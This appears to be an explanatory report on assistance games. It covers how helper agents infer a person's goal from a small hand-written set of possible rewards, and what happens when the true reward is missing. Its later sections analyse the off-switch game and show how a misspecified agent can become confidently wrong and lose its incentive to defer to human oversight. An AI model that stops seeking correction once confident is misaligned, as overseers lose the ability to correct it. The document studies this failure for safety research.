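# Small, hand-written sets of possible rewards in toy assistance agents

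## How an assistance agent learns what a person wants

An assistance agent is a program or robot that helps a person reach a goal that the agent is not told. It watches what the person does, works out which goals would explain those actions, and chooses its own actions accordingly. Researchers model this mathematically as an assistance game, in which a human and an agent act in the same world and share one reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward depends on. Designers of AI systems usually have to state the objective first, whereas in an assistance game the agent has to learn it from the person it serves.

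An assistance agent learns what a person wants only in a narrow sense. It starts with a set of candidate rewards and updates the probability of each as evidence comes in. Someone has to supply that set, and in most published demonstrations the designers wrote a short one and made sure it included the correct reward.

### The game and where it came from

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2007), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues modelled a helper that cannot observe the user's goal. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) named such problems hidden-goal Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step choice, with states, actions and rewards. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed the model at length in a journal article with the same title as the 2007 paper. In these models, the user picks a goal from a finite set, such as the dishes one might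 cook in a kitchen, and the assistant sees every move the user makes but not the goal.

In this early version, the user is part of the environment and follows a fixed rule. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the user a second player, who may act partly to teach the agent. Inverse reinforcement learning is the older problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained the difference in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. A robot that infers the rewards behind a person's morning routine and adopts them as its own will wash its own face and try to drink coffee. A cooperative robot will have the coffee ready while the person is still washing.

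Later papers follow the 2016 definition almost exactly. A game has a set S of world states, one set of actions for the human and another for the agent, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. It also has a set Θ (capital theta) of possible reward parameters, here the reward set. A reward parameter θ can be anything that specifies what the person wants, such as a number, a list of weights or a blueprint. A reward function R(s, aH, aR; θ) turns the state, the two actions and θ into a number. The game also has a starting distribution P0 over states and reward parameters, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

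Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P0. The human sees θ and the agent does not, though both know P0. The agent therefore has a prior, a probability for each member of the reward set before it has observed anything. From then on both act at every step and both receive R. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected shared reward,

J = E[ Σt γ^(t−1) · R(st, aHt, aRt; θ) ],

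an average over the possible values of θ, the accidents of the world and the choices of both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the agent can play optimally while remembering only two things, the current state and its present probabilities over Θ.

In this definition, the true θ comes from the same distribution that the agent uses as its prior, so within the model the true θ is always on the agent's list of possible rewards.

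### One update by hand

Take an agent in a kitchen whose reward set holds two goals, tea and coffee, with a prior of 0.5 on each. The person opens the left-hand cupboard. The agent also needs a human model, an assumption about how likely each action is under each possible reward. Suppose its model gives that move a probability of 0.9 if the person wants tea and 0.3 if the person wants coffee. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and then rescales, so that the results sum to one:

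- tea: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- coffee: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15
- probability of tea after the observation: 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75

Fern and colleagues write the same step as P(g | Ot) = (1/Z) · P(g | Ot−1) · π(a | s, g), where g is a goal, Ot is everything the assistant has observed up to time t, π is the human model and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each observation of this strength triples the odds on tea, so a second raises its probability to 0.9 and a third to about 0.96.

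If soup is added to the list with a prior of zero, no observation can raise its probability. Suppose the person takes out a stockpot, which has a probability of 0.8 for somebody making soup and 0.02 for somebody making tea or coffee. Soup's new share is 0 × 0.8 = 0, and it would still be zero after a hundred stockpots. Tea and coffee keep the probabilities they had, because the stockpot is equally unlikely under both and rescaling removes any sign of how unlikely it was. Leaving soup off the list has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero. With a prior of 0.01, one stockpot would raise soup to about 0.29, and a second, equally strong observation would raise it to 0.94.

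In this report, a reward set has coverage if it includes the person's true reward and the agent assigns that reward a probability above zero. A reward set without coverage is misspecified.

The agent averages the reward of each action over its probabilities and chooses the action with the highest average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with paperclips and staples, in which θ is a number between 0 and 1 and the reward is θ for each paperclip plus 1 − θ for each staple. The person goes first and can make two items. The agent can then make either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the person makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, and the agent starts with all values of θ equally likely. After seeing two staples, the agent spreads its probability evenly between 0 and 1/3, so the mean of θ is 1/6. The expected reward is then 75 for 90 staples, 50 for the mixture and 15 for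 90 paperclips, so the agent makes staples.

The same example shows why a person might teach the agent. Somebody with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples, so making two of them earns 1.02, against 1.00 for one of each. But two staples would lead the agent to make ninety more, worth 45.9 to this person, while one of each would lead it to make the mixture, worth 50. The person therefore gives up 0.02 at first to gain 4.1 later. In the optimal solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, although somebody acting alone would do so only when θ is exactly one half.

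### People who are roughly rational

The figures 0.9 and 0.3 have to come from somewhere. The usual source is the noisily rational (or Boltzmann-rational) human model, on which people choose better actions more often than worse ones, with a probability exponential in their value:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σa′ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ)).

Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s, if θ is what they care about. β sets how rational the person is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. With two cupboards and β = 1, the person chooses the left one with probability 0.9 if its value is about 2.2 higher than the right one's, and with probability 0.3 if its value is about 0.85 lower.

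The formula is a special case of a choice rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still uses it, for a person whose estimate of their own reward improves with time. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat almost any human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, including demonstrating a task, pushing a robot's arm or switching the robot off. They derive the formula by assuming as little as possible about a person beyond the fact that they settle for nearly the best reward.

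The designer has to choose how rational the agent assumes the person is. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the equivalent parameter in a grid-navigation task, the agent lost the least reward at an intermediate value. An agent that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what it sees, while one that expects perfect behaviour cannot distinguish between the many rewards that predict the same path.

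The model also has critics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to other plausible models of noisy choice and argues that accurate inference about human values needs a richer account of people's limits. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the formula cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, it cannot recover the right reward from their behaviour. When an agent has a short list of goals, a flawed human model and a missing goal can both make a person's action look improbable, and the agent can always explain the action as noise. For example, an agent with tea but not soup on its list will interpret a person's use of a stockpot as a mistake in making tea.

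### Rewards as weighted sums

A list of goals suits a kitchen. Many robot tasks involve trade-offs instead, and for these designers usually build the reward from features, measured properties of a state such as the distance to a table. The reward is a weighted sum,

R(s; θ) = θ1·φ1(s) + θ2·φ2(s) + … + θk·φk(s),

where each φ is a feature and the weights θ1 to θk are what the agent must learn. Jeon and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot crossing a room that has a rug in it. It has three weights, for keeping off the rug, for not getting it dirty and for reaching the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran their navigation task with three features and with ten, and gave every weight an even prior between −1 and 1.

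Such a reward set contains infinitely many rewards and can still be very narrow. Suppose the person also dislikes noise, and the designers gave the robot no measure of noise. The omission amounts to certainty that the weight on noise is zero, so every reward that cares about noise to any degree drops out at once. Two paths that differ only in how loud they are will score the same under every θ that remains, and no demonstration can separate them. (A feature that happens to rise and fall with noise can stand in for it, for as long as the two move together.)

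In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) describes a coffee-making robot whose owner usually orders rich drinks but sometimes orders a light one to stay within a weekly calorie budget. The robot has no feature for the budget, so it treats the light orders as mistakes, starts to correct them, and soon serves only rich drinks.

### Small, hand-written and complete

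Toy assistance problems tend to use a small, hand-written set of possible rewards that contains the person's true reward. These properties need not occur together, and even a large set can omit the true reward. In the paperclip game, θ can be any number in an interval, but no value of θ describes a person who would like fewer office supplies.

The source of the possible goals can also vary on its own. Fern and colleagues tested their assistant on guessing which folder a computer user wants, using 810 recorded requests and a simulated user. The possible goals were the 226 folders on the disk, so the list came from the file system rather than a designer. When the assistant considered only folders the user had opened before, and the folders above those, the user needed 1.34 clicks on average. When it considered all 226, the average fell to 1.23. The researchers attributed part of the gain to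 users wanting folders they had never opened.

The reward sets may be small to limit the amount of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the game to a single-agent planning problem in which the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of reward parameters. The planner in this reduced problem must choose a whole rule for the human, with one action for every θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the number of such rules grows exponentially with the size of the reward set. With five human actions, there are 25 rules for two goals and about 95 trillion for twenty. Their method removes an exponential factor from the amount of computation.

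Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give algorithms for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. The running time is polynomial in the number of possible preferences, and in the long run the person and assistant earn at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. A large reward set therefore takes more computation but can still be practical. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a building game with more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with what they say were around ten or fewer in earlier small-scale studies.

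Learning speed depends less directly on the number of goals. Fern and colleagues prove that, in a class of problems where the user can ignore unhelpful help, a simple short-sighted assistant does worse than one that knows the goal by at most the entropy of the goal distribution. This bound grows slowly with the number of equally likely goals, from 3 bits for eight recipes to about 7.8 bits for 226 folders. How clearly the goals differ in the actions they call for may matter more than how many there are, and a designer who writes the list can pick goals that a single move distinguishes.

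In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a person and a robot who each add one block to a stack of two. Together they build one of two shapes, wide (both new blocks at the side) or tall (one at the side, one on top). A person who wants the wide shape must place their block at the side, while one who wants the tall shape can place it in either position. If the robot's prior on wide is b, seeing the person place a block at the side raises the probability of wide to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the person is. A prior of 0.2 rises to only a third, so the robot finishes the tall shape whatever the person does.

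The remedy is for each partner to reason about the other. A side move then means the person wants the wide shape and a top move means they want the tall one, so the robot is certain after one step. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals. The authors call the robot corrigible, meaning open to correction, because the person can steer it to either shape from any prior strictly between 0 and 1.

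The method requires each goal to have its own signalling move, so there can never be more goals than distinguishable moves. Here there are two of each. A person who wanted a third shape could not convey it, and after one move the robot would be certain of the wrong shape.

This is why coverage is the most likely source of safe deference. Deference here means the agent's readiness to let the human decide, for instance by asking first or by accepting being switched off. Hadfield-Menell shows that an agent that is uncertain about what the person values has a reason to seek oversight, and that this reason weakens as the uncertainty shrinks. If the list includes the person's true reward and the agent's model of the person is sound, this is mostly harmless, since the agent stops asking once it has little left to learn. Without coverage, the agent can stop asking while it is still wrong about what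 the person wants.

The people who built these models knew that the list was a weak point. Fern and colleagues assume that the assistant receives the set of goals in advance. They call relaxing this assumption "more problematic", because an assistant can observe states and actions but never goals. They add that a designer can often write a list that is useful though "perhaps not complete". Discussing how to scale the approach up, Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that he thought the inference methods of the time could not handle the kind of uncertainty one would want a truly advanced system to track.

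A demonstration whose reward set is small, hand-written and complete cannot show which of those properties produced the good behaviour. Finding out requires changing one property while keeping the others the same, for example by using a very large set that contains the true reward or a small set that omits it.

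## What published toy agents were told in advance

The agents in most published assistance games start with a complete list of what the person might want, and the only thing they don't know is which item is right.

According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the earlier games with around ten or fewer possible rewards took place in small two-dimensional grids and had unrealistic goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Their examples include Woodward and colleagues' *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) and a 2024 paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. They say both papers relied on human models built from planning or trial-and-error learning, which can differ a lot from how people behave.

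Some agents do not fit that description. Fern and colleagues' folder assistant had a much longer list, and the navigation robot of 2016 had no discrete list.

### A grid and two kitchens

In the navigation task of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the reward is a weighted sum of three or ten features. Each feature is a bump on a map, highest at its centre and fading with distance. The simulated person and the robot both know where the centres are, so the robot has to learn only how good or bad each bump is. The person steers for the first half of the game, then the robot starts from a random square and acts alone. The researchers tested 500 randomly drawn rewards, all built from the same three or ten bumps, so the simulated person could value or dislike any of the marked places but had no other preferences.

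The experiment compared a person who heads straight for the best place with one who tours several good places to teach the robot. Teaching did better on all three measures, and on two of them its advantage was larger with three features than with ten. The researchers concluded that three features make an easier teaching problem. This is direct evidence that a simpler reward set helps, though only for rewards the robot could already represent.

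Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built a kitchen called ChefWorld. The spinach can be absent or chopped, the tomatoes absent, chopped or puréed, and the bread absent, sliced or toasted. The food therefore has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible final states, and a recipe is one of them. The robot's list held two recipes in one demonstration and four in another.

With four equally likely recipes and a fairly rational person (β = 5), the pair cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time when the person acted partly to teach and the robot interpreted the actions as teaching. The rate was 46 per cent when the person acted as though the robot needed no teaching and the robot interpreted the actions that way. With a very erratic person (β = 1), the rates fell to 29 and 24 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing the recipe at random.

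The cooking task of Malik and colleagues works in a similar way. On each turn, the person and the robot can each add one unit of an ingredient, and they earn a reward of 1 if they complete the person's recipe and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, the list held between two and six recipes, and the simulated person always wanted one of them. The researchers tested the robot's robustness by varying the person's behaviour, but not the recipes. With four recipes, the pair succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time when the person taught, even if the person's choices were noisy. When the person did not teach, the pair succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if the person was rational and about 40 per cent if the person's choices were noisy.

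In both kitchens, the robot learns which meal the person wants when the person does nothing. In ChefWorld, the robot initially expects salad, and a person who wants soup waits on the second turn. Someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the robot infers soup. In Malik and colleagues' example, the choice is between a sandwich and soup, and a person who wants the sandwich waits. Someone who wanted soup would have reached for the tomatoes, so the robot infers the sandwich.

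The robot works out what waiting means by elimination, which is sound only if its list of possible rewards is complete. A ChefWorld cook might wait because they want only toast, one of the 18 possible states of the food. With only soup and salad on the list, the robot would still conclude that the cook wants soup.

### Goal banks

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues have given robots longer lists of possible goals in two papers. The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) helps a cook who may switch recipes halfway through. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) steers the person towards moves that reveal the person's goal. Each robot receives a goal bank, which lists every goal the person might have, and a policy bank, which holds ways of carrying out each goal.

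Both kitchens have 30 recipes. The 2026 paper lists them all: four kinds of oatmeal, six parfaits, three pastas, seven salads, six smoothies and four stews. These don't cover every meal the ingredients allow. A parfait can contain any combination of fruit, nuts and chocolate chips, or none of them, which gives eight possible parfaits. The set leaves out the one with only nuts and the one with only chocolate chips, so someone who wants yogurt, oats, sugar and nuts has a goal outside the set.

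The 2025 robot explicitly tests whether the person has changed goals. It keeps up to three subsets of the person's past actions that might belong to the current goal. After each new action, it checks whether any stored way of cooking a listed recipe could have produced one of these subsets. If none could, it infers that the person has switched goals. It then discards past actions, starting with those shared by the fewest recipes, until the rest fit a single recipe, and adds the new action to them.

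This check comes closer than anything else in these papers to noticing an unlisted goal, since it tests whether the list can explain the person's actions at all. But when the list can't explain them, the robot moves to another goal on the same list. In the researchers' example, a person making a salad picks up chocolate, and the robot asks whether the person has given up on the salad. Somebody who wanted chocolate in the salad could trigger the same check. The program that estimates the goal cannot identify an unlisted one either, because the researchers trained it on 10,000 action sequences for each of the 30 recipes and it can only output one of those 30.

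In simulation, the cook could start with any recipe and switch to any of the other 29, which makes 870 pairs. In some runs, the cook also had a 0.1 probability of making a mistake at each step. The robot identified the new goal sooner than the main comparison method did, but every new goal was one of the 30 recipes already in the bank.

The 2026 robot looks for what Ghose and colleagues call critical decision points, moments when different goals require different next actions. It takes steps that suit many recipes, such as fetching a spoon, and leaves the revealing steps to the person. Meals that needed 18.7 steps on average took 0.70 extra steps with this method, compared with 7 to 11 with the three alternatives. The list of goals determines what evidence the robot seeks as well as how it interprets that evidence. Because the robot looks only for moments when the listed goals require different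 actions, it has no reason to look for one that would distinguish a nut parfait from similar meals on the list.

The same paper applies the method to hide-and-seek, where the robot is an opponent rather than an assistant. The simulated hider follows one of six to eight strategies, depending on the map, and the seeker has a model of each. In both papers' real-robot demonstrations, a researcher played the human, so no participant brought their own goal.

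| Agent | Task | Possible rewards | Who wrote them | Tested with a reward outside the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Grid navigation | Any weights from −1 to 1 on 3 or 10 features | Designers chose the features; test weights were random | No |
| Fisac and colleagues | Cooking | 2 or 4 recipes | Designers | No |
| Malik and colleagues | Cooking | 2 to 6 recipes | Designers | Not in the main experiments |
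| Ghose and colleagues, 2025 | Cooking with changes of goal | 30 recipes | Designers | No |
| Ghose and colleagues, 2026 | Cooking | 30 recipes | Designers | No |
| Ghose and colleagues, 2026 | Hide-and-seek | 6 to 8 strategies per map | Designers | No |
| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | Block building | 2 shapes | Designers | No |

The closest thing to an exception is a much older study, in which Fern and colleagues' folder assistant did slightly worse when the researchers limited its list mainly to folders the user had opened before.

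### Two shapes and two places for a block

The block game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac has the smallest set in the table and the strongest guarantee. The person and then the robot complete either the wide shape (both new blocks at the side) or the tall one (one at the side, one on top). The team gains 1 point for each correctly placed block and loses 1 for each misplaced block.

The ceiling on what an ordinary goal-inferring robot can believe after one move comes from its assumption that the person builds as if alone. A perfectly rational lone builder always places the block at the side for the wide shape, but only half the time for the tall one. With a prior of b on the wide shape, Bayes' rule therefore gives

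P(wide | side) = (b × 1) / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b).

For b = 0.2 this is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. The robot then expects 0.67 points from adding its own block at the side and 1.33 from putting it on top, so it chooses the top. The probability reaches one half only if the prior was at least one third. In general, if k moves are best for the person's goal and m moves, including all k, are best for a single rival goal, the limit is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

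A pragmatic robot, one that treats the person's moves as deliberate signals, gets past the limit by imagining a person who anticipates the ordinary robot. Suppose that this imagined person expects the ordinary robot to choose somewhat noisily, with β = 1, and that b is still 0.2. After a side placement the ordinary robot would add its block at the side with probability 0.34 and on top with probability 0.66. After a top placement, which only somebody who wants the tall shape would make, it would choose the side with probability 0.88. The person's expected scores are then:

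- **Wants the wide shape:** 0.68 from a side placement, −0.24 from a top placement.
- **Wants the tall shape:** 1.32 from a side placement, 1.76 from a top placement.

The person who wants the tall shape now has a reason to prefer the top, so the pragmatic robot takes a side placement to mean the wide shape. The person gives up nothing by starting at the top, because a top block followed by a side block makes the same tall shape as the reverse order.

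The noise in the imagined robot is essential. If the ordinary robot always took the better option, it would finish the tall shape after either move, so both moves would be worth the same to each person and neither would carry a signal.

The pragmatic robot also becomes certain after one move only in the limit, as the person becomes perfectly rational. In this example, a side placement raises its probability for the wide shape to about 0.71 if the person has β = 5, and to about 0.95 if the person has β = 10. Both are well above the ordinary robot's maximum of 0.33.

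Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy whenever signalling does not reduce the reward and every goal has its own signals. The second condition means that each goal has at least one move that is best for a person who anticipates the ordinary robot, and that no such move is best for more than one goal.

Because the sets cannot overlap, there can be no more goals than moves. The researchers' algorithm checks for overlap and reports failure as soon as two goals share a move.

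The number of moves also depends on assumptions about what the person wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume that the person does not care where the structure stands or which way it faces, so they count all equivalent side placements as one move. If the person might want the structure to face the window, there would be more possible goals, and more of the placements would count as different moves.

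### Adding a third shape

A tower of four blocks, for example, needs both new blocks on top. If the tower is not on the robot's list, a person who wants it does best to put a block on top. The pragmatic robot is then certain that the person wants the tall shape, and adds its own block at the side. The finished tall shape scores 0 by the person's standards. If the person had started at the side, the robot would have completed the wide shape, which scores −2.

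Adding the tower to the list restores coverage but breaks the guarantee. With equal priors on the three shapes, the ordinary robot assigns 2/3 to wide and 1/3 to tall after a side placement, and 2/3 to the tower and 1/3 to tall after a top placement. A person who wants the tall shape expects a score of 0.68 from either placement, so they have no reason to prefer one, and the extra round of reasoning doesn't change the robot's probabilities. The robot completes the wide shape after a side placement and the tower after a top placement, so the person who wants the tall shape cannot get it.

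Other priors change who loses out, but none solves the problem, because a robot with one fixed response to each of two moves can produce at most two shapes. More turns would help, since two successive choices between two placements can distinguish up to four goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games in which one move suits several goals to future work, and expect these games to need a multi-step procedure. So the limit on the number of goals applies to learning the goal in one move, and a robot with a longer list may still assist well over a longer task.

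The analysis also leaves out some of the evidence that an unlisted goal might produce, such as a person placing a block far away from the others. The researchers exclude such moves because they are exponentially less likely under every listed goal, and they remark that a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. That would be a sensible response to a stray block, but it would not help the person who wants a tower, because their top placement is exactly what the robot expects from somebody who wants the tall shape.

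Lazarski and Fernández Fisac write that their robot lets the person convey and achieve any goal. They proved this for the listed goals under their conditions, but the person and the robot must also attach the same meaning to each move. Hadfield-Menell found a related weakness in a different game, where a robot learns from the person's choices which of several options to take. Strategies that use those choices purely as signals can learn as well as possible, but can also do arbitrarily badly if the person's code differs from the one the robot assumes.

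### Why the designers kept the lists short

The sets were kept small partly for computational reasons. Fisac and colleagues note that their theory extends easily to much more general sets of objectives, and that they used finite ones for "computational tractability and clarity of exposition". In timings by Malik and colleagues with two ingredients, the standard exact method took about 4 seconds for two recipes and 395 seconds for three. With four recipes, it ran out of memory on a machine with 16 gigabytes. Their improved method handled six recipes in about 0.3 seconds.

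Clarity is another good reason to use a small, complete set, which lets researchers isolate one mechanism. In ChefWorld, the two methods use the same four recipes and differ in how the person and the robot take account of each other, so the rise from 46 to 97 per cent is evidence about teaching. If the person had sometimes wanted an unlisted meal, the experiment would have had to separate failures caused by poor communication from those caused by the missing recipe. The block example has two shapes and two moves, so a reader can check every step by hand.

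This defence works for the papers' main claims, which are about how quickly an agent can find the right goal among known alternatives. It is a weaker justification for never testing an unlisted goal, particularly in the later work. With a bank of 30 recipes, such a test would be easy to set up by deleting one recipe from the robot's bank, making it the simulated cook's goal, and repeating this for all 30. Ghose and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on a predefined bank in both papers. In 2025 they name prediction without one as future work, and in 2026 they propose learning or generating the stored policies instead of writing them by hand.

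The designs show what was on each list, but not what the agents would do with a different one. The cook who wants a nut parfait might lose very little, because the nearest listed recipes share most of the steps and the robot could fetch the yogurt, oats, sugar and nuts before it added an unwanted handful of fruit. But the robot might not detect a problem until the fruit was in the glass. The person who wants a tower never gets one. The harm from a missing goal depends on how close the nearest listed goal is, whether the person can undo the robot's mistakes, and whether the agent keeps updating on what the person does after it has become confident.

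## What the mathematics says when the true reward is not on the list

When the true reward is not on the list, more evidence usually makes a Bayesian learner surer of whichever wrong hypothesis fits best. A robot without a tower on its list can therefore grow more confident in the wrong reward even as the person keeps acting like someone who wants a tower.

### Settling on the closest wrong answer

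When one of a learner's hypotheses is true, its probabilities normally concentrate on that hypothesis over a long run of observations. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that if none of the hypotheses is true, the probabilities concentrate, under certain conditions, on a subset of them. The subset may have more than one member, and the probabilities may keep shifting among its members.

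Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the analysis to very large sets of hypotheses. For independent observations, and under conditions on the prior and the complexity of the set, they proved that the probability gathers around the hypothesis closest to the truth. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence,

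D(p ‖ q) = Σx p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) ),

where p(x) is how often the person really makes choice x and q(x) is how often the hypothesis predicts it. The divergence is zero when the two match everywhere. Otherwise it gives the average amount, per observation, by which the hypothesis predicts worse than the truth would. Bayes' rule multiplies in one likelihood for each observation, so small shortfalls compound.

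In a simple example, a person picks tea 50 per cent of the time, coffee 30 per cent and water 20 per cent. The agent has two hypotheses, each combining a reward with a human model. Hypothesis A says that the person prefers tea, and it predicts frequencies of 60, 20 and 20 per cent. Hypothesis B says that the person prefers coffee, and it predicts 20, 60 and 20 per cent. Both hypotheses are false, and the agent starts by assigning them equal probability.

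Each tea triples the odds on A, each coffee divides them by three, and a glass of water leaves them alone. The logarithm of the odds therefore grows on average by

0.5 · ln 3 − 0.3 · ln 3 = 0.2 · ln 3 ≈ 0.22

per observation. This is also the difference between the two divergences, 0.25 for B and 0.03 for A. A typical run of 50 choices has 25 teas and 15 coffees, which makes the odds 3^10, or 59,049 to 1, and the probability of A about 0.99998. Some runs are less lopsided, but in roughly four out of five the agent ends up more than 99 per cent sure of a false hypothesis.

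The agent could use a test other than Bayes' rule to check how well A fits in absolute terms, but the 50 choices that all but eliminate B are too few to cast serious doubt on A. A predicts 30 teas, 10 coffees and 10 waters, and the agent saw 25, 15 and 10. Under a standard goodness-of-fit test, a mismatch at least this large would occur about one time in five even if A were true.

If the designers had put the true frequencies on the list with a prior of 0.01, and split the rest equally between A and B, the true hypothesis would have gained only 0.03 per observation on A. It would have needed about 130 observations to become as probable as A, and after that it would have remained more probable. Omitting the hypothesis gives it a prior of zero, so its probability stays at zero however many observations the agent makes.

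A simple example also shows how the agent's beliefs can fail to settle, as Berk described. Suppose the person chooses tea and coffee 40 per cent of the time each. A and B are then equally close to the truth, and the odds between them depend only on which drink is ahead and by how much. After 50 choices, the lead is typically about six drinks, which gives odds of 729 to 1. The agent will become nearly certain of one hypothesis, later nearly certain of the other, and will keep switching for ever.

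The proof by Kleijn and van der Vaart requires independent observations. Repeated choices among the same drinks are close to independent. Observations in most assistance games are not, because the person reacts to what the agent has just done, so the theorem can suggest what will happen there but doesn't guarantee it. Kleijn and van der Vaart also show that some misspecification is harmless. When a statistician estimates a curve from noisy data and wrongly assumes that the noise is normally distributed, the estimate can still converge on the true curve. Similarly, an agent with the wrong model of people's mistakes might still find the right reward, if that reward is on its list.

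### Good predictions and bad rewards

A hypothesis that predicts a person's choices well can still be badly wrong about what the person values. Suppose the tea drinker cares about variety, which none of the rewards on the agent's list includes. If the agent settles on A, it will bring tea every time, and the person will get no variety.

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans discuss a more extreme case in a post on inverse reinforcement learning with a flawed model. Somebody spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models the person as simply enjoying boring work predicts 99 per cent of their actions correctly. A system that models them as pursuing the goal could predict all of their actions, but small errors in its model of how the work leads to the goal could bring its accuracy below 99 per cent.

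Bayes' rule sets a somewhat lower bar for the second system than a count of correct guesses does. If the first system gives boring work a probability of 0.99 every day, its wrong prediction on day 100 greatly reduces its likelihood. Bayes' rule then favors the second system if it gives the person's actual choices a probability of at least 0.946 on (geometric) average. That is still a demanding standard for a model of somebody's long-term plans, and a system that falls a little short will adopt a reward that gets the purpose of the work wrong.

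Steinhardt and Evans also ran a simulation in which the missing item was a human model. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, and she waits until the last one. One learner assumes that she chooses the best option apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it is very confident that the task matters less to her than the tedium of doing it. When she does the task on the last day, it attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly its initial estimate. A second learner also allows for Alice giving too much weight to the present, as procrastinators do, and it never becomes confident that she does not care about the task. Both learners can represent Alice's true reward, but the first treats her delay as evidence against that reward because it cannot represent her bias toward the present.

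### When it pays to ask

An agent that is confident and wrong does less damage if it lets the person overrule it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when an agent would have an incentive to allow this. In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

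A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the result of waiting is U or 0, whichever is larger. Without asking, the robot has to choose once for all possible values, and the best it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. The gain from deferring is the difference,

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0 for every value of U. It equals the expected harm the human prevents if the robot would otherwise have acted, and the expected benefit the human allows if the robot would otherwise have switched itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the gain, Δ, is strictly positive when the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

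A robot that thinks U is equally likely to be 1 or 2 expects 1.5 whether it acts or asks, so it gains nothing by asking. A second robot assigns probability 0.45 to a value of 1, 0.45 to a value of 2 and 0.1 to a value of −5. It expects 0.45 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.85 from acting and 1.35 from asking, a gain of 0.5. If the true value is −5, both robots would do the same harm by acting, but only the second has a reason to ask first.

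The first robot would have a reason to ask only if some of the rewards on its list made the action bad. If it thought U was equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100, it would be far less sure of the value but still have no reason to ask, because the action is good in all three cases.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Stuart Russell's in which an assistant, Rob, may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob first considers the booking equally likely to have any value to Alice from −40 to 60. In a second, more optimistic version, the range is −10 to 90.

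| What the robot believes about U | Expected value of acting | Expected value of asking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2, equally likely | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1, 10 or 100, equally likely | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| 1 (0.45), 2 (0.45) or −5 (0.1) | 0.85 | 1.35 | 0.5 |
| Anything from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Anything from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the hotel but still has a reason to ask. If the designers had started the range at 0 instead of −10, he would have had no reason to ask, even though his beliefs would have been only slightly different.

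Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated their results with beliefs that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. A bell curve extends without limit in both directions, so the robot always assigns some probability to the action being harmful, and its list of possible rewards can never omit harm. That probability can be very small, though. With a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1, the robot gains about 0.13 by asking a rational human. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it gains about 0.0001, which almost any inconvenience would outweigh.

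### People who press the button by mistake

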